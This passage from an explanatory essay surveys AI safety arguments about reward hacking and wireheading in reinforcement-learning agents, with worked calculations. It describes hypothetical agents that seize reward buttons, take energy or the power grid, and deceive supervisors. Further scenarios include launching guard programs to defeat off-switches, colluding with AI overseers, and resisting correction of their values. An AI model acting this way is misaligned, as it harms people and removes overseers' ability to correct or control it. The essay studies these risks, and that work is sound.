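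The blocking argument works only if the older concept predicts reward well. Suppose half of the candy is stale and gives a reward of 0, and the person can't tell which pieces are stale until they eat them. The value of "candy" then hovers around 0.5. Now suppose they start to notice "signal in my brain" whenever a good piece sets it off. Under the same rule, the signal gains value with each good piece because candy alone predicts too little reward, and candy loses value with each stale piece because it predicts too much. If good and stale pieces alternate, after 20 more pieces the signal is worth 0.60 and candy 0.23. In the long run, the signal gets all the credit and candy's value goes to 0.

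*The technical alignment problem*, a later post in Byrnes's series that he last revised in January 2026, makes a related general point. Many different value functions fit any history of rewards, and one that assigns value to the reward signal itself always fits. One that assigns value to candy can be wrong, because candy sometimes brings less reward than expected. Everitt and Hutter's agent faced the same problem.

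Timing may keep the person valuing candy rather than the reward signal. If credit had gone only to thoughts that came before the reward, the signal would have received none, because the person noticed it too late. A good world-model also helps. Someone who learned to recognize fresh candy by its smell would have a concept that predicts the reward as accurately as the signal does, and sooner. So "Finders Keepers" probably protects an agent's values mainly where the agent understands what causes its rewards.

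*The technical alignment problem* describes a Catch-22 in making the value function more accurate. If the value function predicted reward perfectly, it would rate a plan to hack the reward mechanism very highly. If it remained inaccurate, the agent would want things that differ from what its reward function rewards, which is also a failure. Byrnes proposes judging each change to the value function by whether it brings the agent closer to what its designers intended. By that standard, some changes that would improve its predictions should not happen, and he presents preventing them as an unsolved problem.

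He now sounds more worried about controlling a robot with a remote reward button. In 2021, he thought it was a bad idea, but said that the robot "might or might not" want to grab the button. The 2026 revision warns of an AI that tortures people unless they press it. Between the two, he wrote a dialogue with himself, *Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs*, in which the pessimistic side expects something like wireheading. These later doubts are largely about whether an agent's early values would last as it kept learning.

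### Turner's argument about reinforcement

*Reward is not the optimization target*, by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022), reached a similar conclusion by considering a different kind of system. Turner had written a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning while believing that trained agents try to maximize reward. He came to think this was a mistake that many textbooks encourage. In his view, reward changes an agent's cognition by making some kinds of thinking more likely in some kinds of situations, but it doesn't specify what the agent wants.

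Turner's main example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as looking forward to the company or remembering that the restaurant is close. If the person had instead thought "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", that thought would have gained strength, and repeating this could lead to wireheading. Turner argues that reward doesn't create such thoughts by itself. An agent trained to throw away trash in a blue room could also think about making the wall blue, but nobody expects it to become obsessed with blue walls.

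He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to remove its pleasant associations. A trash-collecting robot may fully understand that pressing a certain button would update its cognition and make it press the button more often. It has no obvious reason to want that update, and it has a reason to avoid it because it would stop collecting trash.

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The definition concerns behavior, so an agent can meet it without representing reward explicitly. In a footnote, Turner applies a version of the test to people. He guesses that most people who aren't very hungry would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. People therefore look somewhat like reward optimizers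 about pizza, though he isn't sure how pleasure relates to reward in the brain. He expects a capable agent to have similar values about reward, but weaker than its other values.

Turner thought two arguments for the opposite view were especially weak. One relies on theorems showing that a learner will eventually find the behavior that earns the most reward. He argues that if those theorems applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine rewarding would end up crossing the world to get it. The theorems hold only if the learner explores far more than any real agent could, since an agent that tried every action would soon kill itself.

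The other argument is that training selects for agents that get high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that want it above all. Training also favors wanting anything that reliably goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors wanting reward, wanting the goal and wanting red things about equally. This shows that selection alone doesn't determine what an agent will want, but it doesn't make wanting reward unlikely. Reward is the only candidate that fits every case, including cases where the goal or the red object doesn't predict reward.

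Turner accepts that an agent that hit its reward button early in training would become more likely to hit it again. He recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do, just as parents should keep cocaine away from a baby. This deliberately limits the agent's exploration until it can be cautious on its own. Even then, as Turner's colleague Quintin Pope noted, the agent might seize the button to stop anyone from using it to change the agent's values.

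### What the argument covers

In September 2023, Turner added a note saying that the post concerns model-free policy-gradient training. In this method, a neural network, the *policy*, takes in a situation and gives the probability of each possible action. It needs no separate world-model or value function for rating imagined plans. The basic version changes the network in the direction

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · R(τ) ]

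where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the action taken at time t, τ is everything that happened in one attempt at the task, R(τ) is the total reward for that attempt, and E is an average over attempts. J is the reward the policy gets on average, and ∇ gives the direction in which to change the network's settings to raise the quantity that follows it. The formula makes actions from well-rewarded attempts more probable, and an attempt with a reward of 10 has ten times the effect of an identical one with a reward of 1.

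R(τ) appears only as a multiplier on the update, so the policy doesn't have to predict it or take it as an input to act. If the robot has never overwritten the register, no attempt in the average contains that action, so the formula doesn't directly make it more probable. The action could still become more likely by accident if an update from one situation also changes the robot's behavior in another. Turner's case is therefore fairly convincing for a simple policy that starts from nothing, but less so for a network that has already learned from human text, because such a network may think about reward before it first receives any. Turner said in 2022 that he hadn't analyzed this case, and in 2025 he acknowledged that training could well reinforce such thoughts.

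The restriction also leaves out the brain-like agent, which does rate imagined plans. Such an agent can use its world-model to predict what would happen if it overwrote the register, without having to try it. In a comment on the post, Jacob Cannell objected that an agent clever enough to foresee how a reward would change it must also foresee the reward, and should normally seek it. Turner replied that people knew vices were habit-forming long before they knew anything about reward circuits. That is a good answer to the claim that the first kind of foresight requires the second, but it doesn't settle what an agent with both would do.

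Turner has since said that the lesson extends beyond the case he analyzed. He grants that a system optimizes reward if it mostly works by searching for plans with high reward, as AIXI does, but he thinks AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by combining search with a learned evaluation of positions, is different from AIXI. Gwern Branwen and Seth Herd have argued that a capable planner would aim at reward. Byrnes, commenting on the original post, said that he would have written it about model-based agents and claimed only that they "won't necessarily" try to maximize reward.

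The weaker claim fits Byrnes's description of the learner better. In his 2021 essay, the agent has a *reward model*, which predicts the reward at each step, and a value function, which predicts reward over the longer term. While imagining a plan, the agent can notice that the two disagree and change one to match the other, without new experience. If the robot's reward model has learned only from parcels, it may predict 0 for overwriting the register, and nothing changes. If it has learned to base its predictions on the register, it predicts 100, and the robot can come to value overwriting just by thinking about it.

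## 2022 to 2024: the case that a capable planner will aim at reward itself

A robot that has only ever sorted parcels has two good explanations of its rewards. It may be rewarded for each parcel that lands in the right bin, or it may be rewarded with whatever number its reward register shows. That number has always matched the number of correctly sorted parcels, so the robot's experience favors neither explanation. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would notice this ambiguity, run a test to resolve it, and end up pursuing the reward signal.

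### The box and the camera

The main example assumes that the problem of measuring what people want is solved. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The designers hope the agent will conclude that its reward is the number on the box (the box hypothesis), but it could also conclude that its reward is the number the camera records (the camera hypothesis).

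The two hypotheses make the same predictions until something comes between the box and the camera. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The software reads the paper, and the agent receives that number as its reward, which the camera hypothesis predicted and the box hypothesis did not. The test can't come out the other way, because the agent learns only from rewards that reach it, and they all arrive through the camera.

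Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent can never tell the message from what the message refers to. If people send a large reward because they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the reward being sent, and no observation can refute this. Everitt and Hutter had noticed the same problem in their own agent.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a host suggested that designers could teach the agent the difference by holding up paper during training and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the operators would need some way to tell it, such as a button that cancels a reward. The camera hypothesis would then become "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which still fits everything the agent has observed. This version would be more complicated, and Cohen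 was interested in whether designers could add enough complications to make an agent dismiss the hypothesis.

### Six assumptions

Cohen defends the argument's six assumptions one by one in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He also describes agents for which most of these assumptions would fail.

| | Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person does | An agent that isn't trying to get reward |
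| 2 | It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them | A very cautious agent that judges each plan by its worst plausible result |
| 3 | It has no large built-in bias against the camera hypothesis | A chess program that has only ever seen chessboards |
| 4 | It can test the hypotheses at little cost | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| 5 | If no theoretical argument can rule out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | An agent sealed in a room with its operator until the task is over |
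| 6 | A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win | An agent not much cleverer than people |

Under assumptions 1 to 4, the agent runs the test and adopts the camera hypothesis. Assumptions 5 and 6 are about whether it could then take control of its reward and keep it.

The chess program shows how much assumption 3 depends on the agent's task. "I get reward for winning at chess" is a far simpler theory than "I am on a planet with a computer that simulates chess, and I get reward when one of its memory cells records a win," so a rational agent might never test the longer one. But an agent that does useful work in the real world needs to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little to what it must already represent.

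In the essay, Cohen estimates the chance that each assumption will fail for a substantial share of the very advanced agents that people build without trying to avoid the problem. His deliberately generous estimates are 40 percent for assumption 2, 25 percent for assumption 3 and 30 percent for assumption 4. After adding other ways people could survive, such as effective laws, he puts the total chance of survival at no more than 61 percent. These numbers are his personal judgments, and a reader who thinks brain-like agents commonly violate assumption 1 or 2 would get a very different total.

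### What the test is worth

Suppose the agent has 100 steps left and normally gets a reward of 0.6 per step. If the camera hypothesis is true, it would get 1.0 per step by controlling what the camera sees. It gives that hypothesis a probability of 10 percent. To test the hypothesis, the agent spends one step holding up a paper that reads "1" instead of working.

If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent gets 1.0 on the test step and on every step after it, for a total of 100 instead of 60. If the box hypothesis is true, the agent loses one step's reward and goes back to work. The expected gain from the test is

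0.1 × 40 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 3.46

In general, with n steps left and an ordinary reward of r, the test is worthwhile when the agent's belief in the camera hypothesis is above

r / (r + n(1 − r))

| Steps left | Ordinary reward | Belief needed for the test to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 23% |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.015% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 50% |

An agent that had to commit to either working or holding up the paper for all 100 steps would choose the paper only if it were at least 60 percent confident that the paper would work. Testing the paper for one step first lowers that threshold to 1.5 percent, because the agent can go back to work if the test fails. So making a planner that looks far ahead fairly confident of the box hypothesis isn't enough to stop it from trying the paper.

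Suppose that, like AIXI, the agent halves the weight of a hypothesis for each extra bit it takes to describe. With 100 steps left, it would still test a camera hypothesis six bits longer than the box hypothesis. With 10,000 steps left, it would still test one 12 bits longer. The chess program's longer theory presumably needs many more than 12 extra bits.

The calculation leaves out the chance that the operators intervene. Suppose they might see the paper and switch the agent off for good right after the test. The agent expects a total of 63.46 if they don't notice and 0.1 if they do, compared with 60 for never testing. The test stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 5.5 percent. Cohen thinks operators are unlikely to have the power and brilliance to block every experiment that requires the agent to give up little reward. That is plausible for an agent much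 cleverer than they are, but close supervision might be enough for a less capable one.

### Where a brain-like agent might not fit

These calculations all rank plans by predicted reward, but on Byrnes's account a brain-like agent doesn't rank plans that way. Such an agent could be as sure of the camera hypothesis as the neuroscientist is of cocaine's effects, and still have no reason to give up anything to test it unless the result could help it get something it already valued.

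The agent might also have a reason to refuse the test. Suppose it values the true number on the box and foresees that a few steps of holding up a "1" would train it to do so forever. A reward planner with the same prospects expects to gain 3.46 from the test, but this agent expects to lose all 60 units of useful work, because it judges the future by its present values. A commenter on Cohen's essay made a similar point with the example of a monk who knows that narcotics would feel better than any meditation but declines them because they would change what he wants.

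An agent that is still unsure what it is supposed to want is less likely to deliberately leave its exploration incomplete in this way, because it has a reason to find out. An agent might also learn the answer by accident, for instance if a stray label reading "1" stuck to the lens.

Cohen argues that an agent can't get reward extremely well across many settings unless it tries to. He imagines an agent that faces a series of new video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to use the early plays to guess what earns points and test its guesses, then apply what it learned in the rest. In Cohen's view this is deliberate reward optimization, and an agent that had found it useful in games would at least consider it elsewhere. Critics on Twitter replied that people learn games the same way, starting with ideas about what counts as success and revising them. Cohen thinks people are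 a poor guide here because many of their desires are innate.

The video game example shows that a versatile agent needs to use reward as evidence about what a task requires, but it doesn't show what the agent would do if reward no longer reflected success at the task. Someone who watches the score closely to learn a new game may not want to edit the file where the computer stores it.

Cohen replies to objections like this that the agent's deeper reasons for seeking reward don't matter. We don't need to know why Edward Snowden wants to enter the White House to predict what would happen if he tried. But an honest player and a cheat behave alike only until they have access to the score file. After that their reasons do matter, and the dispute is about agents that have this kind of access.

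### A network that learns to track reward

The writer and researcher Gwern Branwen objects that Turner's conclusion in *Reward is not the optimization target* doesn't follow even for the model-free methods it covers. One of these methods, REINFORCE, involves no planning, but it can train a network that does something very like planning for reward.

Gwern's example, which he credits to the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, is a gambling machine with two arms. At first, the left arm pays 1 and the right arm pays 0. REINFORCE trains a simple network that receives no input and only chooses an arm, and the network learns to choose left. If the experimenter then ends the training and swaps the arms, the network keeps choosing left forever. If training resumes, the network slowly unlearns choosing left and learns to choose right, and it must relearn after every swap. This network behaves as Turner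 describes, since reward has shaped what it does but it does not pursue reward.

Now suppose the experimenter uses a recurrent network, which has a memory, and feeds it the history of its rewards. REINFORCE trains it in the same way through many swaps, and then the experimenter freezes its connections so that it can no longer learn in the usual sense. After the next swap, it chooses the old arm perhaps five times, gets nothing, and abruptly changes to the other arm. It has learned a strategy for finding the reward.

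A short calculation shows why it might be right for the network to switch arms after about five misses. Suppose the good arm gives a reward 75 percent of the time and the bad arm 25 percent, and the odds that a swap has just happened are 1 to 100. A miss on the arm that used to be good is three times as likely if there has been a swap, so each miss triples the odds. After four misses in a row the odds are 81 to 100, and the network should stay with the same arm. After a fifth they are 243 to 100, and it should switch. The network needn't calculate these odds explicitly, but training rewards it for acting as though it did.

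If the network also received an input showing which arm currently gave reward, it would learn to use that input and could switch arms without a single miss. Gwern points out that, conversely, an engineer could replace the recurrent network with a simple rule that switches arms after enough misses, even though an elaborate model-based process had discovered the rule. So we can't use the label "model-free" on a training method to tell whether the trained network plans. Gwern regards large language models as model-based for a similar reason, because they learn to imitate text written by humans, who are planners.

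This is a good objection to inferring a network's aims from its training method. It is less clear that the recurrent network wants reward in the sense that matters for wireheading. In the gambling task, choosing the good arm and getting the reward are the same event, so we can't apply Turner's test of whether an agent would rather get the reward without doing the task or do the task without getting the reward.

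Suppose the experimenter adds a third arm that gives no reward but writes a 1 into the network's record of past rewards. The network will learn to avoid this arm if the training method counts only real rewards, and to pull it if the method counts the forged ones. If the arm first appears after training has ended, the earlier training doesn't determine what the network will do, for the same reason that the agent couldn't use its experience to distinguish the box from the camera.

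### Better forecasts and stricter pursuit

Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher who used to study dopamine and human decision-making, thinks Turner's post confused the debate by making strong claims about systems unlike the ones people worry about. People make their important decisions by planning with a model of the world, and Herd expects any capable AI to do the same.

Herd thinks people do optimize for reward, but badly. They imagine a few striking outcomes of a plan and roughly average how rewarding each would be. This is part of his explanation for why many people would refuse Nozick's machine. A more capable planner would estimate future reward more accurately and therefore pursue it more strictly.

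For example, suppose an agent earns 0.6 units of reward per step by working. If it seizes the reward signal, it loses 10 units on the first step, because its operators resist, and then earns 1 unit on each of the next 99 steps. A crude planner averages the first step and one typical later step and gets −4.5, which is less than 0.6, so it keeps working. A careful planner adds up all 100 steps and finds that seizing the signal yields 89 units, compared with 60 for working. Both planners have the same goal, and the crude one keeps working only because it miscalculates.

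Herd says explicitly that this is a theoretical argument about agents that choose the plan with the highest estimated sum of future rewards. It seems right for such agents. But an agent could forecast reward accurately and still rank its plans by something else. Better forecasts would make the register robot better at seizing the register and the parcel robot better at sorting parcels, but would give neither a reason to adopt the other's aim.

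Some existing systems rank options by predicted reward. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers, a second network predicts how highly people would rate each one, and a program returns the answer with the highest predicted rating. Improving the second network's predictions directly improves the selection.

Herd's argument is therefore stronger if developers have strong reasons to build agents that rank plans by forecast reward, or if training tends to turn other agents into ones that do. Cohen's video games suggest one such reason, since an agent that can forecast reward in an unfamiliar task can act on the forecast before its value function has adapted to the task.

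### Why wanting the signal would be dangerous

Byrnes thinks it is misleading to picture a wireheading machine as someone on a drug high, useless but not much of a threat, because the machine would plan before it wireheaded. He grants that it might be unable to plan once its internal sense of value was stuck at its maximum, since every thought would seem excellent. But like Ring and Orseau's agent, it would have a reason to protect its control of the signal, so it might first take over its surroundings or the power grid, or build a "bodyguard AI" to protect it while it wireheads.

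Cohen reaches the same conclusion by calculating the agent's expected reward. Once the camera sees a 1 at every step, the agent can increase its expected reward only by making the 1s less likely to stop. Suppose it has a billion steps left and a one-in-a-million chance of losing control of the signal before the first one. Cutting that chance to one in ten million raises its expected total reward by 900. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference. It would therefore compete with people for all the energy on Earth. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* notes that this includes the energy people need to grow food.

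A Hear This Idea host asked why the agent wouldn't do something easier, such as changing a line of its own code. Cohen answered that it might do that too, but that it would still need to stop people from interfering, because an agent that only set its reward to the maximum would expect someone to shut it down the next day.

He also doubts that several common safeguards would work against an agent much cleverer than its overseers. If a person had to approve each action, the agent would need to gain power through actions that looked innocent, which it would have needed to do anyway. An off-switch might not help if the agent had already launched a second program to guard its reward channel. If the overseers were AI systems that wanted reward, the agent could offer to secure their reward signals along with its own.

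A short planning horizon would help more, because an agent that cares only about the next hour of reward has little reason to build long-term defenses around its reward signal. Designers would still have to make sure it couldn't extend that hour by tampering with the clock.

Cohen's argument is about agents that could take over the world. He doesn't expect human-level AI to be an existential danger, except by helping to build something more advanced. People would switch off a weaker agent that did anything visibly bad, so even one that wanted only the reward signal would usually get more of it by behaving well. Good behavior from a weaker agent is therefore poor evidence that a stronger one with the same aims would be safe.

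Herd is less sure that wireheading would decide the outcome. An agent would have to plan a great deal before it could safely take over its reward signal, and if it also cared about people, that would affect its plans. If its drive to wirehead were weak, it might look for a way to secure the signal without harming people, or give up the idea if it couldn't find one.

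## 2025: whether early values last as the agent keeps learning

Cohen's agent starts to pursue the reward signal after testing a hypothesis about where the signal comes from. A brain-like agent might come to pursue it without ever forming such a plan, because it keeps learning. Over a long enough time, the agent should come to value most whatever best predicts reward, and the best predictor is the reward signal itself or its immediate cause.

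Suppose a supervisor presses a button to reward an agent for good work, and each press delivers a reward of 1. The supervisor sometimes misses good work or presses the button when the agent has done none.

| Episodes | Good work | Button press | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 5 | Yes | No | 0 |
| 5 | No | Yes | 1 |

Suppose the value function is a weighted sum, V = a × work + b × press, where "work" and "press" are each 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Any weights that sum to 1 fit the 90 ordinary episodes, including all the weight on work or all of it on the press. The five episodes of unrewarded work fit only if a = 0, and the five undeserved presses fit only if b = 1. The only function of this form that fits all 100 episodes therefore assigns a value of 1 to the press and 0 to the work.

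Such an agent would usually keep working, since work normally leads to a press. Its behavior would change once it could get the press another way.

An agent that already valued its work would not lose that value at once. Under the learning rule from the candy example, the value of every active concept changes by 0.2 times the error. An agent that values work at 1 and the press at 0 predicts the ordinary episodes perfectly, so those episodes don't change its values. If the mistakes come in back-to-back pairs, one overlooked piece of work and one undeserved press, each pair moves a fifth of the remaining value of work to the press.

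| Pairs of mistakes | Value of work | Value of the press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

As with the stale candy, blocking stops protecting the early value once the older concept makes wrong predictions. The result also depends on the agent noticing the press. If it had no concept of the press, the best fit would give work a value of about 0.95, because 90 of the 95 episodes with good work brought a reward.

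### Cookies, clouds and cigarettes

In early 2025, Byrnes had strong intuitions on both sides of this question, so he wrote a dialogue with himself. In it, an optimist and a pessimist argue about an agent with a behaviorist reward function, which depends only on outward behavior and the state of the world. They test their claims on stories about people.

The pessimist imagines a machine that dispenses a cookie whenever a cloud passes overhead. People given cookies this way would care about the cookies rather than the clouds, and would break into the machine if doing so had no other consequences. By analogy, the pessimist argues, an AI would grab its reward button and forget about the task.

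The optimist says credit assignment should favor an object like a cookie over the cloud, because a cookie is easy to notice, arrives just before the reward and predicts it reliably. But a cookie is still an object in the world, not a reward signal. The pessimist accepts this. In return, the optimist concedes that an AI that can see someone reaching for a reward button will come to want the button, and may try to seize it or force the person to press it.

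In the optimist's own story, which leaves out the cookie, someone secretly implants a remote-controlled device in your brain's reward system. They watch you through a one-way mirror and press a button whenever you look at a wispy cloud, so you come to like looking at clouds. Then the experimenter walks in and tells you about the implant. The optimist is sure that you wouldn't immediately stop wanting to look at clouds, but is less sure about what would happen eventually.

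This is a good reason to think that learning how a desire arose doesn't erase it. But it doesn't show that the desire would survive further experience. If the experimenter began to press the button at other times, and you could tell when, you would have a better predictor of reward than clouds. The optimist also concedes that a capable AI, unlike the person in the story, would probably understand from early on how its rewards were produced.

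The pessimist then describes a smoker who has never heard of e-cigarettes. A friend says that e-cigarettes satisfy in every way that cigarettes do, and are cheaper and healthier. The smoker believes this completely, and the friend offers to replace the smoker's cigarettes with e-cigarettes forever. The pessimist thinks the smoker would agree, just as an AI would exchange human approval for control of the reward button as soon as it understood what the button did.

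If this were right, a description alone could move a desire from one object to another. The optimist replies that, by the same argument, a machine built to want paperclips would wirehead, although alignment researchers generally expect it to protect its goal. The optimist adds that a smoker might care whether a cigarette is real, and that the substitute in the story is unrealistically similar to the real thing, since pressing a reward button is nothing like helping someone. The pessimist accepts the objection but is puzzled that the smoker's choice still seems obvious. The optimist attributes this to an unstated assumption in the story that the pull of real cigarettes is weaker than the appeal of better health and lower cost.

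The two also revise the convergence argument. The pessimist had claimed that an agent that fully explored a closed environment would end up wanting only reward. The optimist imagines an environment where the best way to get reward is to recharge batteries under certain conditions, and an agent that has learned to do this. The agent might want reward, or it might just want to recharge batteries under those conditions, and it would behave the same way in either case.

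Giving the agent a way to wirehead inside the environment wouldn't distinguish these desires, because both sides agree that an agent that had tried wireheading would be hooked. Moving it to a new environment where wireheading was possible would be more informative, but its earlier training doesn't determine what it would do there. The regression also leaves the question open. If the reward signal is a third concept that always accompanies the press, with weight c, the 100 episodes require only that b + c = 1. Perfect prediction removes the weight on work, but it doesn't show whether the agent wants the press or the signal.

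The pessimist wins the dialogue with a different argument, which doesn't depend on the agent wanting reward as such. Supervisors make mistakes, so they reward "follow the rules" inconsistently and "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" consistently. Value should therefore move to the second policy, just as it moves from work to the press. An agent with that policy would deceive people and might try to seize power, but it would not need to think about its reward signal.

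### The button and the wire

In April 2025, Byrnes published *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, which criticizes a proposal by the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton for AI that learns mainly from its own experience. Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who had helped run a prize for alignment research and who posts as cousin_it, asked in a comment why a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that made them feel as if they had solved the Riemann hypothesis.

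Byrnes answered that it depends on the pill. If it led to real understanding of something important and to real admiration, the mathematician might gladly accept it and give up on the Riemann hypothesis. They would refuse a pill that gave them a false memory of success, because it would bring neither, and one that supplied only the good feeling, as most people refuse cocaine.

The discussion then turned to an agent that gets a reward whenever someone presses a big red button on the wall. Byrnes expects it to want the button pressed, and to take control of the button if it can. He doesn't think it would necessarily want to break open the wall and short the wire behind the button.

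Slepnev thought this was too delicate. He argued that a very dim agent would enjoy watching videos of the button, a slightly smarter one would care about the real button, and a still smarter one would realize that the wire leads to its own reward circuit and become more interested in that. He concluded that any plan that relies only on the agent's own reinforcement learning will tend toward wireheading, and that people care about reality because evolution did some of the learning for them.

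Byrnes replied that the agent might understand how wires work and even keep similar buttons for its own projects. But it has to judge a plan to short the wire with its current value function, which rates pressing the real button as the best thing in the world. By that standard, shorting the wire would destroy the best thing in the world and brainwash the agent into no longer caring about it. He agreed that an agent that tried it would get hooked.

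As long as the button already predicts every reward, the agent's new concept of the wire gains no value. This effect, called blocking, supports Byrnes's view that understanding the reward circuitry does not by itself make an agent want the reward signal.

But Byrnes's answer to the point about videos helps Slepnev's case. Byrnes said that an agent that watched a video of the button would get no reward afterward and would realize that the video wasn't the real thing. The same kind of correction could shift value from the button to the wire. Suppose the wire sometimes comes loose. The agent sees a press, expects 1 and gets 0, so the value of the button falls to 0.8. On later presses that work, the reward is larger than the agent expects, and the button and the live wire split the missing 0.2 evenly, ending up at 0.9 and 0.1. After 20 such failures, with enough working presses in between, the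 button is worth 0.12 and the wire 0.88.

So Slepnev is right about the direction of learning if the agent sees failures at each link between the button and the circuit. He also asked whether the order of learning matters. Under this rule it does, as in the candy example.

Byrnes's reply has another weakness. Under his own 2021 description of the learner, an agent whose reward model had learned to base its predictions on the wire could come to value a short circuit just by thinking about it. The agent would first judge the plan with its present value function, but that function would soon change.

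The disagreement makes less difference to the people near the button than it might seem, because an agent that wants only the button pressed still has a reason to fight anyone who tries to take it away.

*Reward button alignment*, another 2025 post by Byrnes, considers training an agent to want its reward button pressed. In the comments, one reader doubted that even this desire would last, since people addicted to drugs often wish they could stop wanting them. Byrnes replied that people feel this way because they have many other innate drives that compete with the drug, and that engineers using this method should first switch off the agent's other drives. If he is right, an agent with many drives won't necessarily end up wanting reward.

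### Avoiding the experience

An agent might protect its early values by deliberately leaving some options unexplored, as Byrnes does by never smoking. In the dialogue, the optimist applies this idea to a display that shows an agent a brain signal half a second before each reward. An agent that understood its own learning should refuse to watch, because it would soon come to want the signal to fire.

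People sometimes go further and change their own reward function to fit their values. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* mentions alcoholics who take disulfiram and opioid addicts who take naltrexone. This is almost the reverse of wireheading, because these people make a reward weaker or unpleasant so that they stop pursuing it. An AI that could edit its own code would have more options, such as lowering its learning rate or inspecting each change to its desires before accepting it.

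Not every value would motivate this kind of defense. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, which Byrnes published in August 2025, describes a man leading a long campaign to prevent nuclear war. He would refuse a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is, because the campaign would suffer. A commenter on the post contrasts such goals with the dislike of a bad smell. Someone who walks through a smelly passage on the way to work would happily wear a mask, because disliking a smell doesn't involve wanting to keep smelling and disliking it. An agent that merely found cheating unpleasant might likewise be happy to lose that feeling.

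Byrnes thinks that wanting to protect one's desires from change is a very strong default for capable agents, but not inevitable. Many people, for example, welcome the changes in their desires as they get older.

Avoidance works best when the dangerous experience is distinct and optional, like a first cigarette. The supervisor's mistakes are neither. The agent can try to prevent undeserved presses, but it can't make the supervisor notice every piece of good work. By the same arithmetic as with the loose wire, overlooked work alone would reduce the value of work to 0.59 after five mistakes and 0.12 after 20. This is slower than when both kinds of mistake occur, but the value still shifts to the press in the end. The pessimist in the dialogue similarly argues that Byrnes has had little exposure to nicotine, whereas an AI in training will certainly encounter many wrong rewards.

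Values can also drift by accident. Byrnes imagines an AI that enjoys films of happy people because they happen to trigger its reward function. It sets out to make a nice film of its own, tries different settings, and finds that a strange texture makes the film far more pleasing. Each attempt turns out slightly different from what the agent planned, and if the result brings more reward, the agent aims for that result next time. In this way, it can gradually move toward a flaw in the reward function without ever looking for one.

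When the steps are this small, the agent may never see a reason to refuse. In the dialogue, flattery gradually becomes manipulation, and failing to mention something minor gradually becomes hiding what one has done. An agent that would never force people to approve of it might still learn to distort the truth a little more each week.

Deliberate avoidance may also begin too late, because the agent must first understand how its experiences change its desires, and it learns a great deal before then. The pessimist doubts that the agent would ever have both good values and the ability to protect them at the same time. If its values were already bad, it could use the same ability to protect them from correction.

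Some of Byrnes's critics expected early lessons to last even without deliberate protection. One commenter suggested that an AI would form its values during a critical period, while it was too weak to force people to approve of it. Byrnes answered that the chess program AlphaZero may learn early that losing its queen is bad, but can still recognize a good queen sacrifice later. He expects an agent that keeps learning to correct most of its misplaced desires in the same way, since it will act on them and find out what reward follows.

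He allows two exceptions. An agent can deliberately avoid the situation that would correct it, or it can do something irreversible. If it edits its reward function or sends a copy of itself elsewhere, a later update to the original agent can't undo that. So a single act at the right moment could preserve an early value that would have faded with more experience.

### Too much shaping or too little

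The obvious remedy for convergence is to stop changing the agent's desires at some point. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* examines whether this would help with Byrnes's Catch-22, in which too much shaping leads the agent to exploit every error in its reward function, and too little leaves it with desires its designers would want to correct.

Stopping all updates after a fixed time works only if the agent learns the right desire first. In the regression, the engineers would have to stop before the first few mistakes, and work would already need to have most of the value. Byrnes thinks the wrong desire will often come first. An agent that is punished when someone catches it misleading them can learn "don't mislead people" or "don't get caught misleading people". He expects it to learn the second one earlier, because the other person's annoyance comes right before the punishment,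 and stopping early would then preserve that desire.

Byrnes finds selective limits on changes to the agent's desires more promising. Engineers could locate a concept such as "human flourishing" in the agent's world-model, give it a very high value by hand, and prevent any other desire from becoming as strong. The agent would still learn facts and even form minor new desires. Byrnes doesn't think this would reduce the agent's capabilities much, because the agent can plan ahead without changing its desires, although its learned habits might suffer.

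The main difficulty is that the agent's concepts also change as it learns. Suppose it faces a choice that fits some of what it associates with human flourishing and conflicts with the rest, such as whether to talk an unhappy believer out of their religion. A person can keep imagining the outcomes and see how they feel about them, because the reward function behind their moral reactions is still active. An agent that only has the fixed concept might choose almost at random. People can easily miss this problem because their own idea of flourishing always seems to extend sensibly to new cases.

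A smaller difficulty is that the result depends on what the agent happened to learn first. Designers can study a reward function and ask what would score highly on it, but it is harder to predict which desires an agent will have when it stops changing.

Byrnes offers no solution, and one commenter objected that his terms suggest a safe middle ground that may not exist, since an agent could have both problems at once. In the regression, for example, the agent values the press at 0.67 after five pairs of mistakes, which is enough to make seizing the button attractive. If it has also learned to count careless work as good work, it misapplies the 0.33 that it still assigns to work.

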